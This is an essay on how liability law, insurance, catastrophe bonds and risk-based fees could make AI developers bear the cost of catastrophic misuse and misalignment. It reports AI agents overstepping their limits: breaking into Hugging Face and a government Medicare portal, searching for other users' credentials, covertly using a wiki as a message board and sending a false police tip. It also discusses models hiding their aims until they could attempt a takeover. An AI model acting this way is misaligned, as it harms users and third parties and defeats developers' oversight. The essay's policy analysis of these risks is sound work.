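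This happens because the owners can lose the company only once. The takeover is a hundred times worse for the world than the pandemic, but hardly worse for the owners. Even if the pandemic had only a 1 percent chance of ruining the company, the owners and staff together would bear, on average, the same share of the harm as they would in the takeover. The chance is surely higher if investigators can trace the attack to the developer's model, since governments might shut the company down even before any court awarded damages.

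Whether developers bear more of the cost of misuse or of misalignment depends on the size of the disaster and on whether anyone can still punish the company. If a rogue AI agent, rather than a terrorist, started the same pandemic, the victims and the courts would be the same, but the developer would have no terrorist to blame and would be more likely to lose the company. So for disasters of equal size, developers probably bear more of the cost of misalignment. But misalignment's worst case is much larger, and developers would bear the smallest share of the cost in that case.

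### Does ordinary alignment work prevent the worst cases?

Developers who would bear little of the cost of an AI takeover might still prevent one, if the alignment work that customers pay for also removes the most dangerous failures. An agent that learns not to lie about whether it has finished a job might also learn not to deceive its developer about anything else.

Anthropic's research gives some support for this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is quite different from behaving well, the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about how Claude should act, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. But training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test without improving the results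 of separate audits.

The investigation of the break-ins also produced mixed results. After Anthropic added more alignment training, the models were less likely to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of one hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, which is still alarming. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would do on the real internet.

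Anthropic did not find misalignment this severe in its tests before release, though it had seen milder versions, such as a model that searched for other users' credentials. This is encouraging in one way, because it suggests that serious failures can grow out of small ones that a developer has the chance to fix. But the models in these incidents kept to the tasks they had been given, so we can learn little from the incidents about a system that pursues its own goals and hides them until it is powerful enough to succeed.

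Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow situations. The evidence supports this view better than the hope that one kind of training will solve every problem. Poor generalisation also gives a company a reason to study situations its customers never see, if it cares enough about them.

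Market pressure is weakest when failures are rare. If an agent fails at one task in a hundred, customers complain and the developer fixes it. If it does something catastrophic once in a hundred million tasks, almost no customer will see it, but a developer whose agents perform a billion tasks a day should expect ten such failures daily. Of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A business could run thousands of similar tasks without seeing one.

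Guest and colleagues expect companies to neglect work on large-scale risks, partly because progress on usefulness is easier to measure. They also mention externalities but do not estimate how much of the risk developers bear. The figures for the takeover suggest that developers bear very little of it.

Ordinary alignment work could even make a catastrophe more likely. It could make a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a release would be worth $50 billion to the developer and $4 trillion to the world. A developer with $2 trillion to lose would go ahead once the chance of extinction fell below 2.5 percent. But the world has $8,000 trillion to lose, so the release would benefit the world only if the chance were below 0.05 percent.

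If alignment research cut the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, the developer would release a system it would otherwise have withheld, and expected deaths would rise from zero to 80 million. A further cut to 0.05 percent would be worth $19 billion to the developer's owners and staff, and $76 trillion to the world.

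## Charging developers for near misses

OpenAI bore the cost of investigating its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but nobody has charged it for the risk that the same tests would go much worse. Gabriel Weil thinks courts should charge developers for that kind of risk.

No court could collect most of the damages after a catastrophe, so courts have to charge developers for the risk beforehand, but they can't hear a case until someone has been hurt. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes using near misses, incidents that did limited harm but came from conduct that could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would compensate the people it injured (Weil favors strict liability) and would also owe punitive damages, an award on top of the victims' loss, for the catastrophe it had risked. Weil describes this as a way to "pull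 forward" liability that nobody could enforce later.

### Working out the award

Let r be the yearly chance that a developer's conduct causes a catastrophe, and H the harm the catastrophe would do. The expected harm is rH. Let q be the yearly chance that the same conduct causes a smaller incident that the developer can pay for. If the developer pays only after such an incident, its average bill equals the expected harm when the award is

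rH/q

Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the system also has a 2 percent chance of causing a payable incident, the award should be $50 billion, so that the developer's expected bill is also $1 billion. Shavell's remedy for imperfect tracing works the same way.

A precaution that halved the chance of this catastrophe would be worth $500 million a year to society. At present, a developer that can lose at most $150 billion would save only $7.5 million a year by taking it. Under Weil's rule, the precaution would also reduce the award from $50 billion to $25 billion, saving the developer another $500 million a year on average.

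Weil's drug trial example sets the award too low. In it, 100 participants suffer a total of $10 million of harm. Weil supposes that releasing the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, and he divides that sum among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each. This amount is right only if the incident was certain to happen. If the chance of the incident was 4 percent, as in the earlier table, the developer would expect to pay only $80 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge the developer for the full risk, the court would have to award $50 billion, or $500 million per participant.

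The general formula that Weil gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can avoid this problem. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × CP/CT × EP/EA

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that a court could make it pay for. The last fraction measures how closely this plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. If the only possible incident has a single victim who loses h, then CT is qh and the formula reduces to rH/q. But Weil also suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would bring the mistake back.

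### When the developer can't pay this award either

Weil's example for Filan also included a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, which adds $80 billion of expected harm. With a 2 percent chance of a payable incident, that would add $4 trillion to the award, more than any AI company could pay.

If w is the most the developer can pay, its expected bill for near misses is the smaller of rH and qw. For a developer that can pay at most $150 billion and has a 2 percent chance of an incident each year, qw is $3 billion a year. The rule can therefore charge this developer in full only if the expected harm from catastrophe is $3 billion a year or less. For extinction, that limit corresponds to an annual chance of about one in 27 million.

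The earlier example, a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, is also far beyond the limit. The right award would be $2.5 trillion, and a precaution that cut the chance to 0.1 percent would reduce it to $500 billion. The developer would lose its $150 billion either way. It would still want to avoid near misses, since each one could bankrupt it. But the award would give it no reason to take a precaution that made the disaster less likely unless that precaution also prevented near misses.

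Courts would also have to decide which harms count as too large to pay for. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, though his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let developers prove that they could pay more. If a developer had a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that size, and courts would count only larger ones in the punitive award.

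### Why the small harm must be related to the large one

Suppose a developer can install a filter that catches its agents' petty frauds before anyone loses money. The filter cuts the annual chance of an incident the developer must pay for from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, but the agents are still as willing to do something worse. If juries kept awarding $50 billion per incident, the developer's expected annual bill would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. It would therefore pay up to $900 million a year for a filter that prevents the small frauds that serve as warnings but doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely.

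A jury that understood the filter would raise the award to $500 billion to make up for incidents being rarer. But the developer could pay only $150 billion of that, so it would still save $700 million a year. Weil told Filan that he worries about companies removing the small, payable harms without solving the larger problem.

He proposes putting most of the punitive damages on injuries whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. He measures this connection with an elasticity, which is 1 if the precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. In the formula, EP is the elasticity for this plaintiff's kind of injury, and EA is the average for all payable harms.

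For example, an agent might have a 1 percent chance of deceiving its supervisors and a 1 percent chance of miscalculating a drug dose, either of which would cause $50 million of harm. Suppose the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the miscalculation. If the expected catastrophic harm is $1 billion, the formula gives about $83 billion for the deception and $17 billion for the miscalculation. The developer's expected bill is still $1 billion, but it now has five times as much reason to prevent deception as to prevent miscalculation.

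The link matters even more when the developer can't pay the whole award. The precaution in the earlier example cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. If it also cuts the chance of a near miss from 2 to 0.4 percent, the developer saves $2.4 billion a year in near-miss awards, on top of the $600 million it would have saved anyway. It would then pay up to $3 billion for the precaution, which is five times as much as before but still far too little, given that the precaution is worth $40 billion to society.

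Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts will easily find small harms with this kind of link to a catastrophe. He would rather have the government insure developers for a fee based on their risk. His doubt is reasonable, because the link depends on how the developer fixes the problem as well as on what went wrong. Anthropic's experiments with alignment training showed that some fixes carry over to other situations much better than others. A court would have to guess which kind of fix a developer would choose, and the cheapest one may do little to prevent the catastrophe.

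### A 500-to-1 award

If the payable incident did $100 million of harm, a $50 billion award would be 500 times the victims' loss. In 1996 the US Supreme Court struck down an award with the same ratio against BMW, which had sold a repainted car as new. In 2003 it said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. At nine to one, the developer would owe $900 million in punitive damages, and its expected bill for a $1 billion risk would be $18 million.

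In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Almost everyone who would die in a catastrophe is outside the lawsuit, and a near miss hasn't harmed them.

One precedent helps Weil's case. In 1993 the Court upheld a punitive award of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more if it had succeeded. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, whereas Weil wants punitive damages even against developers that took reasonable care. State courts normally require malice or recklessness, and he expects that victims of AI will be unable to prove either in most cases.

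Weil does not expect judges to drop that requirement. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts have not followed their advice. Many people see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, so punishing a company that did nothing blameworthy seems unfair to them.

Weil has more hope for legislation. A state legislature could remove the malice requirement, and he suggested to Filan that a statute might also meet the Supreme Court's concern that companies should have fair notice of a punishment. A statute would help less with the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, because it can't override a constitutional limit. Developers would probably challenge the first $50 billion award up to the Supreme Court, and they might well win.

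A statute could also send part of the money to an AI safety fund, another idea in Weil's paper. Otherwise, someone with a $100,000 injury could receive $20 million, which might lead a few people to try to get hurt.

### Estimating a one-in-ten-thousand chance

Weil suggests that experts test the system for each route to catastrophe they can think of. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is able to cause a catastrophe that way, and another the chance that it would do so if able. If both are 1 percent, the chance of that catastrophe is 0.01 percent. Adding up the chances for all the routes tested gives a minimum for the total risk, because the testers will not have thought of every route.

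The jury would have to estimate how risky the system should have looked to the developer when it was trained or released. By the time of the trial, the developer has probably withdrawn the system, so it poses almost no danger. The failure also makes the system look more dangerous than it may have seemed before. Neither fact should change the estimate directly, though Weil thinks the way a system failed can help show what its developer should have known.

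Juries already set damages for pain and suffering after hearing opposing experts, and Weil argues that juries' mistakes will not distort incentives if their estimates are right on average. He also points out that regulators would need an estimate of the same risk to set rules.

The point about regulators is a good one, but it isn't enough for juries to be right on average when a developer can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, and nine juries in ten find no risk while the tenth finds a 0.1 percent chance. Their average estimate is correct, but the tenth jury would award $500 billion, of which the developer could pay only $150 billion. The average payment per incident would then be $15 billion instead of $50 billion. Experts on AI risk disagree at least as much as the juries in this example.

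A fixed formula would leave juries less room to disagree. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one before Weil did. Under Hanson's formula, the award rises with the number of items an incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil told Filan that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary and that many of the items were matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula, which a legislature could write into a statute.

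Trout adds that such uncertain awards might lead developers to spend on lawyers instead of safety. After an incident, a developer would pay lawyers $4 billion to lower its chance of owing $50 billion by ten percentage points, because that reduces its expected bill by $5 billion. If it expects its lawyers to win half the time, the rule gives it only half the intended incentive to be careful.

### Disasters that give no warning

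A developer that doesn't expect a near miss has little to fear from Weil's rule. The table shows what happens to the $1 billion risk as payable incidents become rarer, for a developer that can lose at most $150 billion.

| Yearly chance of a payable incident | Award needed | Developer's expected near-miss bill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 2% | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.5% | $200 billion | $750 million |
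| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $150 million |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $15 million |

In the last row, a near miss is no more likely than the catastrophe, and the rule recovers only 1.5 percent of the expected harm. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that his rule would not work for risks like this.

He told Filan that the approach could work without any near misses, but developers would have to believe that a dangerous system would probably cause a harm they could be made to pay for before it caused a catastrophe. If they believed this and took enough care, courts might never have to award damages.

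### Which dangers give better warnings?

A failed terrorist attack can be an excellent warning. If a terrorist used a model's advice to make a virus and infected only five people, the victims could sue, and the link to pandemic risk would be obvious. But many failed attacks injure nobody, so there are no injured plaintiffs. When the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993, the strain was harmless and the neighbours noticed little more than a bad smell. A plot that the police stop in time also injures nobody.

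Ordinary crime is far more common but less informative about catastrophic risk. A developer can prevent its model from helping with phishing emails without making it harder to get advice on bioweapons. The main exception is a trick that gets past all of a model's safeguards at once, because fixing that weakness would help prevent both kinds of misuse.

Copies of a misaligned model share its flaws, so one small failure can reveal a danger in all of them. There were many such failures in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that, besides the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a covert message board, leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and broke into a private Australian government Medicare portal. These cases show that misaligned systems can cause small harms before they cause large ones.

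But few of these cases would have led to a large lawsuit. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and the tip went to spam, so nobody had much of a loss to sue over. Anthropic apparently found the incidents only months later, when it searched old records.

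A developer facing a $50 billion award might not search its records, so Weil's rule would work much better with a duty to look for incidents and report them. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that President Trump's AI task force told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. Such a duty is hard to enforce when only the developer has the records.

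The more serious worry is that a capable system might hide its aims until it was strong enough to succeed. Weil expects at least some systems to fail earlier. One might aim only to finish its current task, even if it is caught afterwards. Another might attempt a takeover and fail. Drawing on work by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Weil notes that a system that waits risks being retrained by its developer to have different goals, so it might act early even with a poor chance of success.

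For now, misalignment seems more likely than misuse to produce informative near misses, because the failures are frequent and come from the model itself. This could change as models improve. A system that is good at deception may give fewer warnings just as it becomes more dangerous, while misuse will presumably keep producing near misses because terrorists will still make mistakes.

### What courts and legislators have done

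As of early December 2026, no court or legislature appears to have adopted Weil's idea. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in February at which he would present it as part of a liability framework, and said that he regularly consults with legislators.

Lawmakers have proposed other responses to near misses. Days after OpenAI confirmed the attack on Hugging Face, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down a model immediately, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, like David Sacks, would rather rely on existing liability law than on new rules, but under that law developers pay for the harm they cause, not for catastrophes they narrowly avoid.

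State bills that expand liability also deal mainly with harm that has already happened. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) summarizes a New York bill that would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI system. The bill would apply only if the user neither intended nor expected what the system did, so it covers misalignment but not most misuse. It was still in committee in January 2026, and the summary mentions no damages for near misses. According to *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, Michigan legislators have considered punitive damages for chatbots that endanger children, but only if the child suffered actual harm.

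The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill the advocacy group wrote for states, would impose strict liability only after a catastrophe. The thresholds include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries and $1 billion of property damage. An accident that killed 90 people but could easily have killed a million would not reach the threshold for deaths. The bill comes closest to Weil's idea in its treatment of power grids and other critical infrastructure. Any significant disruption counts as catastrophic, and the bill does not limit the penalties the state can seek. But it does not direct courts to consider how much worse the disruption could have been.

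An Illinois bill uses similar thresholds for the opposite purpose. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that it would protect developers from civil liability if their models were used to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or to do $1 billion of property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) adds that developers would have to publish safety reports and would lose the protection if they had acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer with $150 billion could pay only 1.5 percent of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, so that is all the bill would save it. The bill would matter most for disasters costing between $1 billion and $150 billion, which a large developer could pay for in full.

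## Pooling the bill: compulsory cover, joint liability and the state

Several proposals would have insurers, rival developers, investors or governments help pay for a disaster too large for one developer to cover. This would help victims, but it would make the developer more careful only if its own costs rose with the danger before anything went wrong.

One way to compare the proposals is by how they would change the developer's incentive to take the precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.5 to 0.1 percent. The precaution is worth $40 billion a year to society, but under liability alone it is worth only $600 million a year to the developer.

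### How the nuclear industry shares the bill

In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities mostly refused to build plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required plant owners to carry insurance and limited their liability. The table uses current figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

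| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, out of yearly premiums | $500 million |
| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | $15 billion, at $158 million per reactor |
| Surcharge | The same owners | $750 million, at 5 percent extra per reactor |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount |

The owners pay nothing toward the second layer until an accident uses up the first. Each then owes the same amount per reactor, in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year, however careful it has been. In return, the industry's liability for one accident is capped at about $16.3 billion. After a severe release of radiation, owners lose most of their legal defences.

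Claims have never reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the Japanese public. If one American reactor did that much harm, the industry would pay about 18 percent of it. The company at fault, if it owned no other reactors, would pay about $166 million on top of its premiums, or 0.2 percent of the damage. Liability therefore gives an owner very little reason to prevent the worst accidents. A much stronger reason is that a meltdown would ruin a reactor worth billions of dollars.

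Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay to insure the harm above it. In 1990 the economists Dubin and Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest, even though the industry had been running reactors for decades. Estimates for AI would probably differ even more.

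### Did insurers make reactors safer?

Nuclear insurers have been good at judging danger. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, and it charges more for plants they rate as riskier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these ratings match the regulator's findings and the industry's confidential safety scores fairly well. In 1981 researchers used the premiums to work out that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's leading study had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate had been closer.

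That doesn't show that insurers prevented any accidents. Much of the credit may belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and spread good practice. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the two top executives lost their jobs as a result. Insurers gave the institute some of its power, because the mutual that covers damage to the plants requires its members to belong to the institute. But owners also feared regulators and a loss of public trust, so it is hard to isolate the effect of insurance.

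Petrol stations provide better evidence. Yin, Kunreuther and White, cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. When one state replaced its public clean-up fund with private insurance, costly leaks fell by more than 20 percent. Private insurers charged risky stations more, which the public fund had not done. Likewise, an AI developer has reason to become safer only if doing so lowers what it pays.

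### A nuclear-style rule for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal adapts the nuclear liability system to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, so nobody could sue the business that used the model, and insurers would not have to hold money against several policies for the same disaster. The law would also cap the developer's liability and require the developer to carry insurance.

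The cap is the weakest part of the plan. Trout argues that a cap does no harm if it is well above what developers could pay, and that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make them do less business without making them more careful. In 2024, $200 billion was far more than a company like Anthropic could have paid. It is now about a ninth of Anthropic's market value, so the cap could protect shareholders from losses they would otherwise bear.

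With a $200 billion cap, and enough insurance and assets to pay it, the precaution would be worth $800 million a year to the developer, or 2 percent of its value to society. With a $20 billion cap, about as much as commercial insurers could cover, it would be worth only $80 million. That is much less than the $600 million it would be worth under ordinary liability, so a cap low enough to make the risk insurable could also make a rich developer more careless.

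Compulsory insurance is still useful because it makes an overconfident developer pay premiums before anything goes wrong. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout recommends requiring only the leading developers to carry cover, of at least about $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement by buying cover from their own subsidiaries, as the largest companies otherwise would.

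Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. He expects the ordinary market to fail if the required cover goes much beyond $500 million. If developers then did not form the mutual insurer he favours, he would have the government force insurers into a pool.

At a premium of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. But the precaution would cut expected claims on the policy by only $8 million a year, so most of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty. Weil sees a benefit in this, because a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to inspect. He accepts that extreme risks will hardly affect the price, so he would require insurers to disclose their assessments of those risks and make them liable for false assessments.

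Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) adds government money to a similar plan. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would pay for frequent smaller losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. This would compensate more victims, but unless the government charged for its share of the risk, developers would have no additional reason to prevent the largest disasters.

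These plans can cover both misuse and misalignment if the law defines a catastrophe by the harm done. Price-Anderson, which authorizes cover for new reactors until 2065, already covers some accidents that result from theft or sabotage. As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes. The closest bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil argues that an amendment could replace the auditors with insurers.

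### Making rivals pay

When an American insurer fails, the other insurers in the state usually have to help pay its customers' claims. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes the same arrangement for AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier developers owing more.

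Suppose five leading developers can each pay $150 billion. Together they could pay $750 billion, or 7.5 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. The developer at fault would still lose its own $150 billion, so the precaution would still be worth $600 million a year to it. But the precaution would now be worth as much to each of its four rivals, because the disaster would bankrupt them too. Together, the five would have reason to spend up to $3 billion a year on it.

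The rivals might therefore watch one another closely. Their engineers would know better than most regulators whether a company's safety tests were serious, and the companies could agree on standards and outside audits. Friedman also expects them to share tools for controlling AI systems. At present a developer gains little when a competitor copies its safety research, but under joint liability the developer would be less likely to have to pay for an accident the competitor caused.

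However, each rival would prefer the others to do the monitoring. Suppose an inspection programme that costs $1 billion a year would get the risky developer to take the precaution. The programme is worth $2.4 billion a year to the four rivals together but only $600 million to each, so none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost by forming a mutual insurer that charged all of them. Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, want a mutual to enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research.

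Friedman's formula for sharing the bill would also need work. He suggests measuring each developer's riskiness by factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, much as US bank insurance uses a formula to set each bank's contribution. These factors mostly measure size, so a developer could reduce its share by training smaller models but not by testing its models more thoroughly.

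Companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices, or adopt standards that a start-up can't afford. Friedman would consider exempting safety agreements from competition law, although he thinks genuine ones would probably be legal already. Sharing liability would also give developers a common interest in defeating victims' claims. At present, a developer might be happy to see a rival exposed after a disaster. If it had to help pay the damages, it would want to prevent the disaster but might help hide the cause afterwards.

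The developers might also go bankrupt together. A disaster that killed a million people would probably drive down every AI company's share price, and governments might shut down rivals that used similar methods. If each rival could then pay only $30 billion, the four would contribute $120 billion instead of $600 billion. Price-Anderson avoids mass bankruptcy by limiting each reactor owner's payment, but a similar limit would give AI developers less reason to watch their rivals. If each owed at most $10 billion for another company's disaster, the precaution would be worth only $40 million a year to each rival.

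In most cases, Friedman wants the company at fault to use up its own money before its rivals contribute, because it might otherwise take more risks at their expense. He would allow exceptions for a developer worth saving, such as one close to a safety breakthrough. The other companies could then lend it money instead of donating it.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose a narrower joint liability, limited to companies that helped create the harmful AI model. Suppose a large developer publishes a model, and a smaller developer with enough computing power to fall under the bill modifies it and causes a foreseeable catastrophe within five years. The victims could collect full damages from the large developer, which could then try to recover part of the money from the smaller one. This would give the large developer a reason to care what others might do with its model, but not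 about rivals that build their own.

Friedman intends his plan to cover both accidents and deliberate attacks. But a developer's rivals would pay only after a court found that developer liable, and that finding is less certain when a terrorist is the obvious culprit. Insurers and reactor owners already work under similar rules, but no jurisdiction seems to have adopted either version for AI.

### Selling the risk to investors

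Catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, could raise money from investors outside the AI industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI, with a price that depends on how safe the developer is.

Investors might put $100 million into a separate company, which would keep the money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors interest, called a coupon. If no catastrophe happened before the bond ended, the investors would get their money back. If one did, some or all of the money would go toward the damages instead. The developer would pay the coupon either way, so it would bear a cost even before any disaster.

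If e is the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year, the coupon is

e + m × e

where m is the extra reward for taking the risk. The proposal suggests 2 percent for e and 4 to 6 for m, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. With m at 5, a developer that cut e from 2 to 1 percent would save $6 million a year on a $100 million bond, although investors' expected losses would fall by only $1 million. For the harm it covers, then, the bond would reward safety generously.

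But the bonds would cover very little harm. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons, their bonds would provide only $350 million to $500 million. Under the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion. Even if one developer had a $5 billion bond to itself, taking the precaution against the $10 trillion disaster would lower its coupon by only about $120 million a year. Investors also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because they couldn't use the money afterwards anyway.

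A Catastrophic Risk Index, based on audits and tests of each developer's models, would set the coupon that developer pays. Suppose the index implied that investors would lose an average of 1 percent of their money a year, so the coupon was 6 percent, but the true expected loss was 8 percent. Investors would on average lose more than they earned, while the developer would have a cheap bond and little reason to fix the problem. At the same ratio of coupon to expected loss, a correct index would have produced a coupon of 48 percent. The developer would then have had to become safer or, if the law didn't require the bond, do without it.

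Investors could ignore the index and demand more, but they might not discover the mistake until a disaster happened. The developer could also improve its score without becoming safer, as happened when Anthropic trained models on cases like those in a test. If developers chose and paid whoever ran the index, its scores could become too lenient, as credit ratings did before the 2008 financial crisis.

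Whether the bond covered misuse or misalignment would depend on what triggered the payout. A court award could cover both but might take years. A measurable event would be faster. The bond could pay out when an AI system gained access to resources beyond a set limit, but this would miss a terrorist who made a virus with a model's advice. It could instead pay out when total losses from AI across the industry passed a threshold. That would cover both, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a careless rival.

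Google's parent company, Alphabet, used catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover in 2020, so at least one AI developer is familiar with them. Nobody appears to have issued one for an AI disaster, and no jurisdiction appears to require one.

### A fee before anything goes wrong

Trout's other 2024 proposal, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would have the government insure developers against disasters too large for anyone else to cover. Every company that trained a model above a certain size would have to take part and pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

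If the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster were 0.5 percent, the right fee would be $50 billion a year. The precaution would lower the fee to $10 billion, so the developer would save the full $40 billion that the precaution is worth to society. No other design here would save the developer nearly as much for taking it. Like strict liability for a company that can pay, the fee would also stop projects that do more harm than good.

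The fee affects the developer's decision when the developer pays it, so it would work even if the government spent the money the next day and never paid a claim. The size of the company also matters much less, because a developer that can't afford the fee can't legally train the model.

This is why a fee can apply even to the risk of extinction. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, since none would be left to pay. For those risks, the insurance would never pay out, and the fee works only as a Pigouvian tax. In Weil's example of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the fee would be $80 billion, and almost any developer would rather wait six months for better tools than pay it. At a 1 percent chance, the fee would be $800 trillion, which amounts to a ban.

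A government might not charge that much even if it agreed about the odds. If the US counted only the lives of its own 340 million people, the fee for the one-in-a-million risk would fall from $80 billion to $3.4 billion. Other countries would then bear most of the danger without any say in the fee.

### When the government gets the risk wrong

An insurer that charges too little eventually loses money, but a government could underestimate the chance of extinction for decades without any sign of its mistake. The table shows how such errors would change the fee for the $10 trillion disaster.

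| Government's estimate of the risk | Yearly fee without the precaution | Yearly fee with it | What the developer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | $500 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| Correct | $50 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Ten times too low | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| A hundred times too low | $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |

An estimate ten times too high could put the developer out of business, because even if it took the precaution, its fee would be more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the recent rate. An estimate ten times too low would still give the developer nearly seven times as much reason to take the precaution as liability does now. But if the government also paid the developer's damages, an estimate more than about 67 times too low would be worse than having no scheme, and experts disagree by at least that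 much.

The fee must also fall when a developer becomes safer. The US government used to charge nuclear plants for the insurance it provided according to their maximum power output, which rewarded owners for building smaller reactors but not for running them carefully. Trout wants his fee to depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. On its own, that formula wouldn't reward care either, so the government would also have to judge each developer's precautions. His plan leaves room for individual fees.

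Trout would get the estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, because they know the most about their own models. Developers also have the most reason to lie, so he proposes using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

Suppose 30 percent of the experts think a disaster is likely enough to require a high fee, but the group had predicted that only 15 percent would. Everyone who gave that answer would earn a bonus based on

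log(actual share / predicted share)

which is positive here because the answer was twice as common as expected. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others realize, so they should expect to earn the most by giving it honestly. This holds only if they think most other people are being honest too.

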